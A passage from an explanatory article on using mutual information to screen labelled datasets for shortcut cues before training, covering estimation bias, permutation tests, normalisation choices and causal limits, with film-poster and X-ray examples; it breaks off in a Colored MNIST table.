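# Using mutual information to screen a dataset for shortcuts before training, and what the screen cannot show

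## What does it mean to screen a dataset for shortcuts before training?

Machine-learning classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled, such as films with their genres or X-ray images with their diagnoses. Anything that varies with the label in those examples can help a classifier reach the right answer, whether or not it has much to do with the task. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the conditions where people mean to use the model. To screen a dataset for shortcuts is to look for such cues in the data itself, before anyone fits a model to it. One scores each recorded feature of the examples by how strongly it goes with the label, then sorts the features by score. The usual score is mutual information, a quantity from information theory. (The classifier may well start from a general-purpose model that already exists. "Before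 training" means before anyone trains it on the dataset at hand.)

*Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017) introduced MM-IMDb, a dataset of 25,959 films with their posters, plot summaries and genres, for predicting a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *FiLoRA* that a genre classifier may rely on the poster's colour or typography, which correlate with genre but are not central to it. Most people would expect a good classifier to work mainly from the plot.

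The colour cue is plausible. *Movie Genre Classification by Language Augmentation and Shot Sampling* (2022), which measured films, not posters, found that horror was the darkest genre and that family films and animation were brighter. If posters look like the films they advertise, a classifier could do well by associating dark posters with horror, without using the plot. It would then misclassify a horror film with a pastel poster, and perhaps a whole catalogue from a decade when posters were designed differently.

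### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is part of the task as people understand it, such as the plot when classifying films by genre or facial expression when recognising emotion. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the dataset for reasons outside the task. The dataset alone does not determine which features are core and which are spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label, but the person who set the task wants the answer to depend on the bird. If that person had asked for a classification by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird's shape would be spurious.

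A spurious feature does little harm if its association with the label holds wherever people use the model. It can cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that a hospital places in the picture. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, the network could make a reasonable guess from the hospital alone, but the token did not have the same association with pneumonia at a new hospital.

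The meaning of "shortcut" varies slightly between papers. Geirhos and colleagues use it for the decision rule a model learns, while the 2024 survey uses it only when a model relies on a spurious correlation. A screen takes place before there is any model, so it can only look for cues that could lead to a shortcut.

It often makes sense to score related features together as a feature group. Chung and colleagues use groups such as semantic content, visual appearance, acoustic properties and background. Their main subject is a method for steering what a model relies on, but before intervening on any model, they also screened a film dataset and two emotion datasets by ranking the feature groups in each according to their mutual information with the labels.

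### How much does a cue tell about the label?

Take a thousand films, 500 of them horror and 500 family films. Somebody who has to guess the genre of a film drawn at random, knowing nothing else, is in the same position as somebody guessing a coin toss. Information theory measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the label Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible labels. With two equally common labels, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. If 990 of the thousand films were horror, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits, because guessing "horror" would rarely be wrong.

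Now let the guesser see whether the poster is dark. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over dark and bright posters, is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), where X is the cue. Mutual information is the difference. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, describes it as the amount by which knowing the features reduces the uncertainty about the class:

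I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose that 450 of the 500 horror films have dark posters, and 50 of the 500 family films do. The cue then agrees with the label 90% of the time. A guesser who sees a dark poster can say "horror" and be wrong one time in ten, and the same goes for "family" on a bright poster. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a one-in-ten chance, which people write as H(0.1):

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

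The colour of the poster carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the colour agreed with the label only 80% of the time, it would carry 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

| How often the cue agrees with a balanced two-way label | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

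Mutual information is far from linear in accuracy. When a cue's agreement with the label drops from 90% to 80%, it loses nearly half its information. A cue with 60% agreement scores close to zero in a ranking, although it predicts the label ten percentage points better than chance. The direction of the association doesn't matter, so a cue that agrees with the label only 10% of the time carries the same 0.53 bits as one that agrees 90% of the time, because one can predict the opposite label.

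An equivalent formula works directly from a table of counts:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Each term compares how often a value of the cue and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other. In the film example "dark and horror" makes up 0.45 of the films, where independence would predict 0.25. Adding up all four combinations gives 0.53 bits again. As Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, note, frequency counts are enough to estimate the probabilities when the variables are discrete. A cue with four values and a label with three classes need twelve joint counts. (Small samples distort the estimates, sometimes badly.)

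Mutual information picks up any kind of dependence. The more familiar correlation coefficient measures linear relations between numbers, so it doesn't suit categories such as genre. Mutual information also stays the same if someone records brightness on a different scale, as long as the conversion loses no information.

Cues overlap, and for that there is conditional mutual information, the information X gives about Y once a third variable Z is already known:

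I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Suppose the typeface on the poster agrees with the genre 80% of the time, so that it carries 0.28 bits of information about the genre by itself. Suppose also that typeface and brightness vary independently among films of the same genre. If the brightness is already known, the typeface adds only about 0.10 bits, because much of its information about the genre overlaps with that from brightness. A second, identical measurement of brightness would add nothing.

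### A list of features to keep, or a list of suspects

Screening for shortcuts borrows its mathematics from feature selection, the problem of deciding which inputs to give a model. Battiti was concerned with neural networks that had too many inputs, which slowed training and made the networks larger than the problem required. Battiti's procedure scores every candidate feature by its mutual information with the class and takes the best one. It then keeps adding whichever feature scores highest after a penalty for overlap with the features already chosen. Battiti notes that this selection happens before learning starts and so does not depend on the learning process.

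A method of this sort is called a filter. The alternatives involve the model. A wrapper repeatedly trains the classifier on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that works best, while an embedded method builds the selection into a particular learning algorithm. Vergara and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, credit Battiti with pioneering filters based on mutual information and review two decades of refinements. Filters were attractive in fields like gene expression, where, according to Guyon and Elisseeff, a study might have fewer than 100 patients and 6,000 to 60,000 variables per patient. More recently, Muvunza, Kraev and colleagues (2025), in *MINERVA*, train a neural network to estimate mutual information and test the resulting filter on fraud data.

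In all such rankings, a high score conventionally indicates a valuable variable, as Guyon and Elisseeff state. This is reasonable if the dataset represents the conditions in which the model will be used. Screening for shortcuts means dropping that assumption. The scores and their order can stay the same, but the highest-ranked features are now the ones to question.

Feature selection and shortcut screening treat mistakes differently. Muvunza and colleagues distinguish selections that omit a feature that generated the label from selections that include every such feature plus some surplus ones. They consider the omission damaging, but hold that surplus features may fail to make the data smaller without compromising the later prediction task. For someone screening for shortcuts, a surplus feature that predicts the label is the whole problem. For example, a filter would select brightness if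 it predicted which films are labeled horror, even though brightness does not make a film a horror film.

*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) sorts grammatical patterns in film reviews by their mutual information with the label, positive or negative. As one would hope, the most informative patterns included adjectives, adverbs and nouns that express strong approval or disapproval. The method also recovered a known shortcut, the numerical ratings that some reviewers write into their text. A classifier can predict the label from these ratings without understanding the review. An ordinary filter would keep both the adjectives and the ratings.

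The ranking is therefore only part of the screen. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic. They suspect that shortcut features tend to have a disproportionately high association with the label, so they take the top-ranked features as candidates. To count as a potential shortcut, a feature must also have no evident causal or protocol-level connection to the class, and must behave unreliably across environments or datasets. The ranking shows only the association, so checking the other two criteria requires knowledge of how networks work and data from another environment or dataset.

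### Why not wait for the model?

Many researchers train the classifier first and then investigate what it relies on. Screening the dataset first takes less computation. As Guyon and Elisseeff observe, ranking n variables requires only computing n scores and sorting them. For a dataset with forty recorded features, that means forty small tables of counts, whereas a wrapper needs many rounds of training. This comparison somewhat understates the work of screening, because it assumes that the features already exist as columns in a table. Clinical site and year of collection often do, but a person or another model usually has to annotate a feature like the colour scheme of a film poster first.

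The result also doesn't depend on a choice of model. Wang and colleagues object to after-the-fact diagnosis in their field because its findings hold only for one classifier examined with one interpretation tool. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for auditing medical datasets, arguing that methods that examine how a feature affects a task model's accuracy cannot assess the risk in the dataset apart from the assumptions built into that model. A hospital that replaces its classifier can still use an earlier audit of the same data. However, a score computed without a model cannot show which of several informative cues a given model would pick up.

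The most serious reason to screen before training is that the usual test doesn't reveal shortcuts. Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so a shortcut in the training data also works on the test data. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures without it, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what they looked like.

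On the original kind of test picture, rules based on shape, position and the number of white pixels all give the same answers. The pixel rule works because the moons were smaller. Testing on such pictures can't distinguish these rules, however many pictures are used. A random split puts the same accidental patterns from data collection in both the training and test sets, so a high test score may only show that those patterns are still present. Drenkow and colleagues make the same point about medical data, where a biased test set can hide a model's reliance on spurious associations.

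If the star and moon pictures contain equal numbers of each, the quadrant and the shape each carry one full bit about the label, so a screen could not show which rule is the right one. But if somebody had recorded the quadrant, it would appear at the top of the screen's list, and a person reading the list would probably ask why a star's position should matter, a question the test score would give them no reason to ask.

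People often examine the data less than they examine the model. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in network traffic classification. Many studies remove obvious identifiers, such as a packet's source and destination addresses, but overlook subtler sources of shortcut information.

### Monitoring a network during training

A quite different technique uses mutual information to detect shortcuts during training. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) track I(X;Z), the mutual information between a network's input X and its internal representation Z, the encoding of the input from which the network computes its answer. They expect I(X;Z) to drop when the network begins to exploit a shortcut, because the shortcut lets it discard nearly everything else in the input.

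In their first experiment, the researchers trained a network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and put a small white patch in one corner of every even digit in the training set. I(X;Z) rose at first and then fell sharply, and from about that point the network did worse on digits without the patch. The fall was less marked when only some of the even digits had the patch. They found a similar pattern with photographs of faces, selected so that the men had black hair and the women blonde hair. I(X;Z) levelled off on these photographs, while on data without the shortcut it kept rising to a higher value.

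The two techniques have little in common beyond the formula. In a screen, X is a single named feature, the other variable is the label, and a high value is the warning sign. In monitoring, X is the entire input, the other variable exists only once there is a network, and the warning sign is a low or falling value. Monitoring needs no list of candidate features, which helps when nobody has thought of the right one. It indicates roughly when a network began to use a shortcut, but not what the shortcut was. In the digit experiment, identifying the patch required a separate saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer.

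It is also much harder to apply. Adnan and colleagues could compute their estimates, which are upper bounds, only for idealised networks of infinite width, a limitation they acknowledge. They could recognise a suspiciously low curve partly because they could compare it with one from the same task without the shortcut. Someone with a single dataset of unknown quality can't make that comparison.

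## How is the ranking computed, and what distorts the scores?

The arithmetic of the film example carries over to a real dataset almost unchanged. A basic screen goes like this:

1. List the cues that a model might pick up.
2. Record the value of every cue for every example, from metadata, by measurement or by annotation.
3. Turn each cue into a manageable number of categories.
4. Count how often each category occurs with each label.
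5. Compute I(X;Y) from the counts.
6. Shuffle the labels at random and recompute the score, many times over, to see what the cue would score by chance.
7. Sort the cues by how far they exceed that chance level.

Counting and computing take a few lines of code. Most of the distortions come from the other steps.

### Recording the cues

Drenkow and colleagues audited the ISIC 2019 collection of skin-lesion images, which lists each image's height, width and year of collection. These attributes can be proxies for the camera or the clinic, even though they look irrelevant to a diagnosis. Chung and colleagues used annotated feature tags for their film and emotion datasets, and sorted the tags into groups with a hierarchical taxonomy.

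Annotation errors usually lower a score. If annotators misjudge the brightness of one poster in ten, regardless of genre, the recorded brightness agrees with the genre for 82% of films instead of 90%, and its score drops from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. Errors that depend on the label can raise the score. Someone who knows that a film is horror may be more likely to call its poster dark, so it is better to hide the labels from annotators. Blanks should count as a separate value, because a field that one hospital never fills in can reveal the hospital.

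### Scoring a group of features

A group such as "background" contains several features, and there are several ways to give it a single score. The most faithful is the joint information, which treats every combination of values as one value of a larger variable. The chain rule splits it into steps:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

For a poster's brightness and typeface, the total is 0.531 + 0.105 ≈ 0.64 bits. In a larger group, each additional feature adds the information it provides about the label once all the earlier features are known.

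Adding up the features' individual scores double-counts any information they share. Suppose a dataset contains brightness twice, under two names. Each column scores 0.53 bits, so the sum is 1.06 bits, which is impossible for a label with 1 bit of entropy. The average and the maximum never exceed the label entropy, but adding an irrelevant feature to the group lowers the average, and the maximum reflects only the highest-scoring feature.

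| Group (scores in bits) | Joint | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and an exact copy of it | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Brightness and typeface | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Brightness and a coin toss | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The joint score can also exceed the sum of the individual scores if two features are informative only in combination. Chung and colleagues describe their score as the mutual information between feature group annotations and labels. That description fits more than one of these columns, so Chung and colleagues' values may not be comparable with joint scores from another study.

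Joint information also distorts the ranking, because it favors larger groups. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so by the chain rule adding features to a group can't lower its joint score. A background group of twenty features therefore has an advantage over an acoustic group of three, and a ranking that includes both partly reflects group size. Splitting the large groups until all have about the same number of features reduces the problem.

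The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, can be used to divide a group's joint score among its features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added to the group. *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2024) applies this method to another measure of dependence, but it works equally well with mutual information. Brightness contributes 0.53 bits if added first and 0.36 if added after typeface, so its share is about 0.44 bits. Typeface's share is 0.19 bits, and the two shares add up to the joint score, apart from rounding. Two identical copies of brightness would get 0.27 bits each. The method needs a score for every subset of the group, which for twenty features means more than a million subsets.

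### Why noise scores above zero

A score computed from counts is almost never exactly zero, even if the cue has nothing to do with the label. If you toss a coin for each of the thousand films, the heads almost certainly won't split evenly between horror and family films, and that small imbalance raises the score above zero.

For a cue with |X| values, a label with |Y| classes and N examples, the average excess is roughly

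(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives this from an older result about entropy. An entropy estimated from counts over k categories is on average too low by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats, the unit for natural logarithms (dividing by ln 2 converts to bits). Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). The joint table has |X| times |Y| categories, far more than either variable alone, so H(X,Y) has the largest underestimate. Because H(X,Y) is subtracted, the mutual information estimate is too high.

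With 50 feature values, 20 classes and 10,000 examples, a feature that is pure noise scores about 0.07 bits, more than twice the score of a real yes/no cue that agrees with a balanced two-way label 60% of the time. Ranking by raw score therefore tends to put features with many values, such as camera model and postcode, near the top.

Bâ illustrates the problem using a motor insurance portfolio with three age classes of driver and four classes of claim severity. The true mutual information between age and severity is about 0.014 bits. In a sample of 100 drivers, the estimate exceeds this by about 0.043 bits on average, which is three times the true value. Bâ recommends subtracting the expected excess for samples of up to 200 and considers it negligible from about 500. This seems too relaxed, because at 500 drivers the excess is still about 60% of the true value, even though the table has only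 twelve cells. Larger tables need correspondingly more data.

Scores for groups of features are inflated the most, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added feature. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 possible combinations. If all ten are coin tosses, their joint score on a thousand films is still about 0.63 bits, which is higher than the score for poster brightness.

The extreme case is a record number that is unique to each film. Every value occurs with exactly one label, so H(Y|X) is zero in the table and the score equals the full label entropy, here 1 bit. This happens however the labels are arranged. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) examines the same effect in the regions into which a neural network divides its inputs. The finest divisions put nearly every input in its own region, and there the raw scores were on average within 0.004 bits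 of the label entropy. Subtracting the expected excess gave an average of −2.5 bits, an impossible value. Three more elaborate corrections left the average within 0.07 bits of the label entropy, which is arguably worse because the error is not apparent from the score. The raw scores also varied least between repeated runs where they were most biased, so a stable score is not evidence of an accurate one.

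The paper recommends reporting the number of occupied regions divided by the number of examples. The same check works for a metadata column. If the column has nearly as many distinct values as there are examples, its raw score is worthless.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the chance baseline by shuffling the labels instead of using a formula. It keeps the cue's column fixed, repeatedly shuffles the labels at random, and computes the score each time. Shuffling breaks any real association but preserves the frequency of every value and label, so the resulting scores show what chance produces in this table. Their average is the baseline to subtract from the real score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, so a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a score.

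This deals correctly with the record number. Every shuffle also scores 1 bit, so nothing remains after subtraction.

A quicker approximation works for well-filled tables. If cue and label are independent, 2N times the score in nats follows a chi-squared distribution with (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) degrees of freedom. For a yes/no cue, a two-way label and 100 examples, the usual 5% threshold is 0.028 bits. A cue with 60% agreement scores 0.029 bits, just above the threshold. Bâ notes that correcting the score for bias doesn't change the test result if the threshold is shifted by the same amount. The correction matters for estimating how strong an association is.

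Both methods assume that the examples are independent of one another. Ten photographs of the same skin lesion share a diagnosis and probably a camera. Shuffling them separately breaks up that cluster and makes the chance level too low. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by removing repeated images of the same lesion, which reduced their skin-lesion dataset from 10,015 images to 7,387. One could also keep all the images and shuffle by patient, so that each patient's images stay together.

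A conditional score, I(X;Y|Z), needs a more restricted shuffle. To test what typeface adds once brightness is known, the shuffle should exchange typeface values only between films of similar brightness. Otherwise, it will also destroy the association between typeface and brightness. Pavlak and colleagues used 1,000 restricted shuffles of this kind per test when they checked whether a network could recover recorded attributes from the images.

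A p-value is a poor basis for ranking the cues. In a large dataset even a trivial association is statistically significant, and among forty irrelevant cues about two will pass at the 5% level by chance. According to Steck's *Ranking by Dependence* (2012), the p-values of strong associations also come so close to their limit that rounding errors dominate.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores in bits are hard to compare between datasets, because no cue can carry more information than the label's entropy. In the fraud data that Muvunza and colleagues used, only 0.1% of the labels are positive. A perfect cue would score about 0.011 bits there, compared with 1 bit for the films. Many researchers therefore rescale the score. Normalised mutual information usually divides it by the average of H(X) and H(Y). Adjusted mutual information (AMI) also subtracts the chance level:

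AMI(X,Y) = ( I(X;Y) − E[I] ) / ( max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I] )

Here E[I] is the average score under shuffling. An unrelated cue scores about 0, sometimes slightly less, and a cue scores 1 only if it and the label determine each other completely. Wang and colleagues chose this version for their traffic data because plain mutual information favours features with many values.

AMI removes that distortion but can introduce the opposite one. The table lists the scores that different kinds of cue would get on the thousand films, where all the studios are the same size.

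| Cue | Raw score (bits) | Divided by average entropy | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 90% agreement | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Typeface, 80% agreement | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One of 50 studios, each making only one genre | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| One of 50 studios, unrelated to genre | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unique record number | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0 |

When each studio makes only one genre, the studio always identifies the genre. Yet both rescaled scores rank studio below brightness, which is wrong for one film in ten, and AMI even ranks it below typeface. This happens because the denominator grows with the number of bits needed to identify the studio. Identifying one of 50 studios takes 5.6 bits, and only 1 of those bits concerns the genre. AMI comes from research on comparing two clusterings of the same objects, where it makes sense to penalize surplus detail. In a screen, that penalty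 is a mistake because a model can still use the studio as a shortcut despite the extra detail.

It works better here to keep the subtraction but replace the maximum in the denominator with H(Y). The result is the share of the label's uncertainty that the cue removes, beyond chance. It is 1 for the studios that make only one genre and 0.53 for brightness. For the record number it is undefined (zero divided by zero), so one has to drop such columns first.

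Steck reached the related conclusion that dividing by the average entropy underrates many-valued variables when there is plenty of data. Steck also showed that subtracting the average chance score does not make a ranking fair, because the chance scores of many-valued features fluctuate more. Suppose that, on the thousand films, the presence of a border on the poster scores 0.006 bits and the illustrator, who is one of 50, scores 0.042. Chance would give about 0.001 for the border and 0.035 for the illustrator. Subtracting these leaves 0.005 and 0.007, so the illustrator still ranks higher. But chance scores typically vary by about 0.007 bits for a 50-valued cue and only 0.001 for a yes/no cue, so the border's excess is about five times its typical variation, while the illustrator's is about equal to its own.

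Steck's remedy is a score called standardized information:

SI = √(2N · I) − √d

where I is the raw score in nats and d is (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1). For weak associations it is proportional to the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds chance. For strong associations in large datasets, it ranks features in the same order as mutual information itself. In the example, the border scores 1.9 and the illustrator 0.6.

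### How precise is a score?

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed with another sample of the same size. With a thousand films, the usual large-sample approximation gives intervals of about 0.53 ± 0.06 bits for brightness and 0.28 ± 0.05 bits for typeface. With a hundred films, the intervals widen to ± 0.19 and ± 0.16 and overlap.

The bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It draws a new sample of the same size from the dataset, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Redoing the whole ranking each time also shows how often a cue stays in the top five, which is closer to what people want to know. Neither kind of interval corrects bias, so an interval only makes sense together with a chance correction. The raw score can't be negative, so for a useless cue an interval from bootstrapped raw scores will normally lie entirely above zero. The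 resamples also contain duplicates, which push the scores up further.

### Features on a continuous scale

Brightness is a number, so calling a poster "dark" requires a cut-off. With several categories, the bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of examples. Too few bins can hide an association. For example, if very dark and very bright posters both belonged to horror films and medium ones to family films, a split at the median could score zero. Too many bins bring back the noise problem.

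Sometimes it is better to treat each value of a numeric attribute as its own category than to group the values into ranges. If one clinic's camera produces images 1,022 pixels wide and another's produces images 1,024 pixels wide, any sensible range of widths will group the two cameras' images together.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* shows how much scores can depend on the number of bins. Across 15 small networks trained on handwritten digits, scores from two bins per dimension had a correlation of 0.88 with the paper's own estimates. With thirty bins per dimension and the standard bias correction, the correlation was −0.89, so the choice of bins almost reversed the order. These networks had several dimensions to bin at once, which multiplies the number of cells. Scores for a single metadata column are much less sensitive to the number of bins, but it is still worth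 trying two or three bin counts to see whether the ranking changes.

Nearest-neighbour estimators don't use bins. The best known is KSG, published by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger in 2004. The version for class labels works roughly like this. For each film, it finds the distance in brightness to, say, the third-nearest film of the same genre. It then counts all the films within that distance, whatever their genre. The other genre will be as common in this neighbourhood as in the whole dataset if brightness is unrelated to genre, and rarer if brightness is informative.

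KSG assumes that exact ties are rare. In five networks in the ReLU paper, between 23% and 78% of the data points had identical representations, so the distance to their nearest neighbours was zero and the neighbourhood contained the whole tied group. KSG's estimates were zero or close to it, with raw values as low as −3.1 bits, while two count-based methods gave between 0.2 and 0.9 bits. Metadata contain many ties, for example in rounded ages and default camera settings, so a count table is safer for them.

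Nearest-neighbour estimates are also less accurate when a group has many continuous features. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to estimate mutual information, using 625,000 synthetic datasets for which it was known. Each dataset had 10 to 500 examples and up to 32 dimensions. On new datasets from families of distributions included in the training data, the network's squared error was about a tenth of KSG's, and on families not included it was about a fifth. In a test with 32 features, only two of which affected the outcome, the network was also better than KSG at finding those two.

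A learned estimator such as MIST is limited by its training data. Gritsai and colleagues mention that discrete distributions might cause problems, and a typical screen uses class labels and categorical metadata, which are discrete. The estimates can't go beyond the range seen in training, and there is no proof that they converge on the true value as the sample grows. A second version also predicts intervals, but their upper limits failed in 4.3% of cases on distribution families seen in training and in 27.5% on unfamiliar ones. Counting and shuffling remain the better choice for an ordinary table of recorded cues, while MIST is more attractive for groups of numerical cues with a numerical target.

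MINERVA, the method of Muvunza and colleagues, trains a new network on each dataset. The network T assigns a number to every pair of a feature set and a label, and training raises this lower bound on the mutual information (in nats):

I(X;Y) ≥ E[T] over real pairs − ln E[e^T] over shuffled pairs

The bound rises as the network gets better at telling real pairs from shuffled ones. A second stage gives every feature a weight and applies a penalty that pushes the weights of dispensable features towards zero. The method therefore evaluates all the features together and can find those that matter only in combination. On the fraud data, with 3 million transactions, it kept 160 of 214 features, and a classifier trained on those did about as well as one trained on all of them. With a stronger penalty, it kept 90 features and the results were slightly worse.

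MINERVA needs a lot of data, though. It builds on the estimator MINE, whose average squared error was more than a hundred times that of KSG in tests by Gritsai and colleagues on samples of up to 500.

### A kernel-based alternative

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence without estimating any probabilities. It starts from a kernel, a function that says how similar two examples are. One table, K_X, holds the similarity of every pair of examples according to their features, and another, K_Y, holds their similarity according to the label. For n examples, the formula that Pelegrina and colleagues use is

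HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

The matrix H subtracts the row and column averages, and taking the trace, tr, here means multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high if examples with similar features also tend to have similar labels. A group of features is as easy to score as a single feature, because one can compute the similarities from all its columns at once.

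The raw value depends on the scale of the data, so Pelegrina and colleagues use a normalised version, NOCCO, which runs from 0 to 1. Neither measure is in bits, so one can't compare either with a label's entropy. The result also depends on the choice of kernel, much as a binned score depends on the bins, and with some kernels a score of zero does not guarantee independence. The tables grow with the square of the sample size, so 10,000 examples require 100 million similarities. The permutation test is just as necessary here, because unrelated features score above zero in finite samples.

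### DataEval's Balance measure

Anyone who doesn't want to program this can use *Balance*, a measure in DataEval, an open-source library for examining datasets. It takes the class labels and metadata factors, which can include image statistics, location or sensor type, and returns the mutual information between each factor and the label. It also scores every pair of factors, which helps spot two columns that record the same thing.

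The software classifies a factor as discrete or continuous by its share of unique values. It estimates mutual information from count tables for discrete factors and from nearest neighbours for continuous ones, then divides the estimate by the average entropy of the two variables. For continuous factors, it estimates entropy from bins rather than nearest neighbours. The two methods can give inconsistent results, so the ratio occasionally exceeds 1.

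According to the documentation, the scores are not adjusted for chance, and random labels generally score above zero. The developers left the adjustment out because the standard adjusted versions cover only pairs of categorical variables. A user can estimate the chance score by rerunning the measure on shuffled labels. Dividing by the average entropy can also rank a factor with many values too low, as with the studios in the film example.

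A companion measure scores each class separately, which matters when there are many classes. Suppose a dataset has 20 equally common classes, and a watermark appears on every image of one class and nowhere else. The watermark accounts for only 0.29 of the 4.32 bits of label entropy, or 7%, so it could easily rank far down overall. In the score for its own class, it would get the maximum of 1.

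## Why can a highly informative feature be spurious?

A ranking can be free of every distortion described so far and still fail to separate shortcuts from sound features. Chung and colleagues conclude from their own rankings that mutual information alone can't distinguish core from spurious features. The reason is a short argument:

1. Mutual information depends only on the joint distribution of feature and label, that is, on how often each value occurs with each label.
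2. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.
3. These structures therefore get the same score, so no value of the score can identify the structure that produced it.

Whether an association will hold where people use the model depends on what produced it. Even a strong association can come from conditions that easily change, so a highly informative feature can still be a shortcut.

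### One table, five possible histories

Take 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and a cue that agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 450 | 50 |
| Cue absent | 50 | 450 |

The cue carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, like the dark posters in the film example. At least five processes could have produced this table (all the numbers are invented).

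- The cue causes the label. Half the patients recently had flu. Of these, 90% went on to develop pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others.
- The label causes the cue. Pneumonia produces a white patch on the lung in 90% of the patients who have it, and 10% of the other patients have a patch for some other reason.
- A common cause drives both. Half the images come from a hospital that puts a metal token in every picture and where 90% of the patients have pneumonia. The rest come from a hospital that uses no tokens and where 10% do.
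- Selection links them. The archive held 1,800 images, and whether a patient was lying down had nothing to do with pneumonia, so each of the four combinations had 450 images. A curator who thought of pneumonia patients as bedridden discarded eight of every nine images that didn't fit, which left 50 standing patients with pneumonia and 50 lying patients without it.
- The label leaks into the cue. The cue is an antibiotic prescription, which doctors wrote for 90% of the patients after diagnosing pneumonia and for 10% of the others because of some other infection.

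These histories don't always show whether a feature is core or spurious. The white patch is an effect of the disease, yet it is what a radiologist looks for. A leaked prescription is also an effect of the disease, or at least of the diagnosis, but it hasn't been written yet when the model is supposed to make its prediction. Some cues are hard to classify. In the intensive-care records that Drenkow and colleagues audited, for example, ventilator use presumably reflects how ill the staff already thought the patient was.

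Selection can create an association where none existed. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models the habits of people who write or choose examples as a rule for rejecting some of them. If a person rejects a mismatched example with probability r and draws again, the share of matching labels among examples with the feature rises from 50% to 1/(2 − r). With r = 8/9 this is 90%, as in the table. Rejecting only half the mismatches raises it to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased proportion.

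A sensible rule for selecting data can also create a spurious correlation. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

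### The score is the same when the association reverses

Suppose a developer trains a model on the X-rays with the tokens and then installs it in another region, where the hospital that uses tokens mostly treats broken bones. There, token and pneumonia match in only 10% of cases. Mutual information doesn't depend on the direction of the association, so the token carries 0.53 bits in both regions, but the accuracy of the rule "a token means pneumonia" drops from 90% to 10%.

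Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset that works this way, Colored MNIST. *Fishr* (2021) gives the recipe. The label states whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9, and the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label to a different extent in each part of the data. This gives the following scores if the labels are balanced:

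| Part of the data | Colour agrees with label | Information from colour (bits) | Information from shape (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 90% | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Second training set | 80% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Both training sets pooled | 85% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
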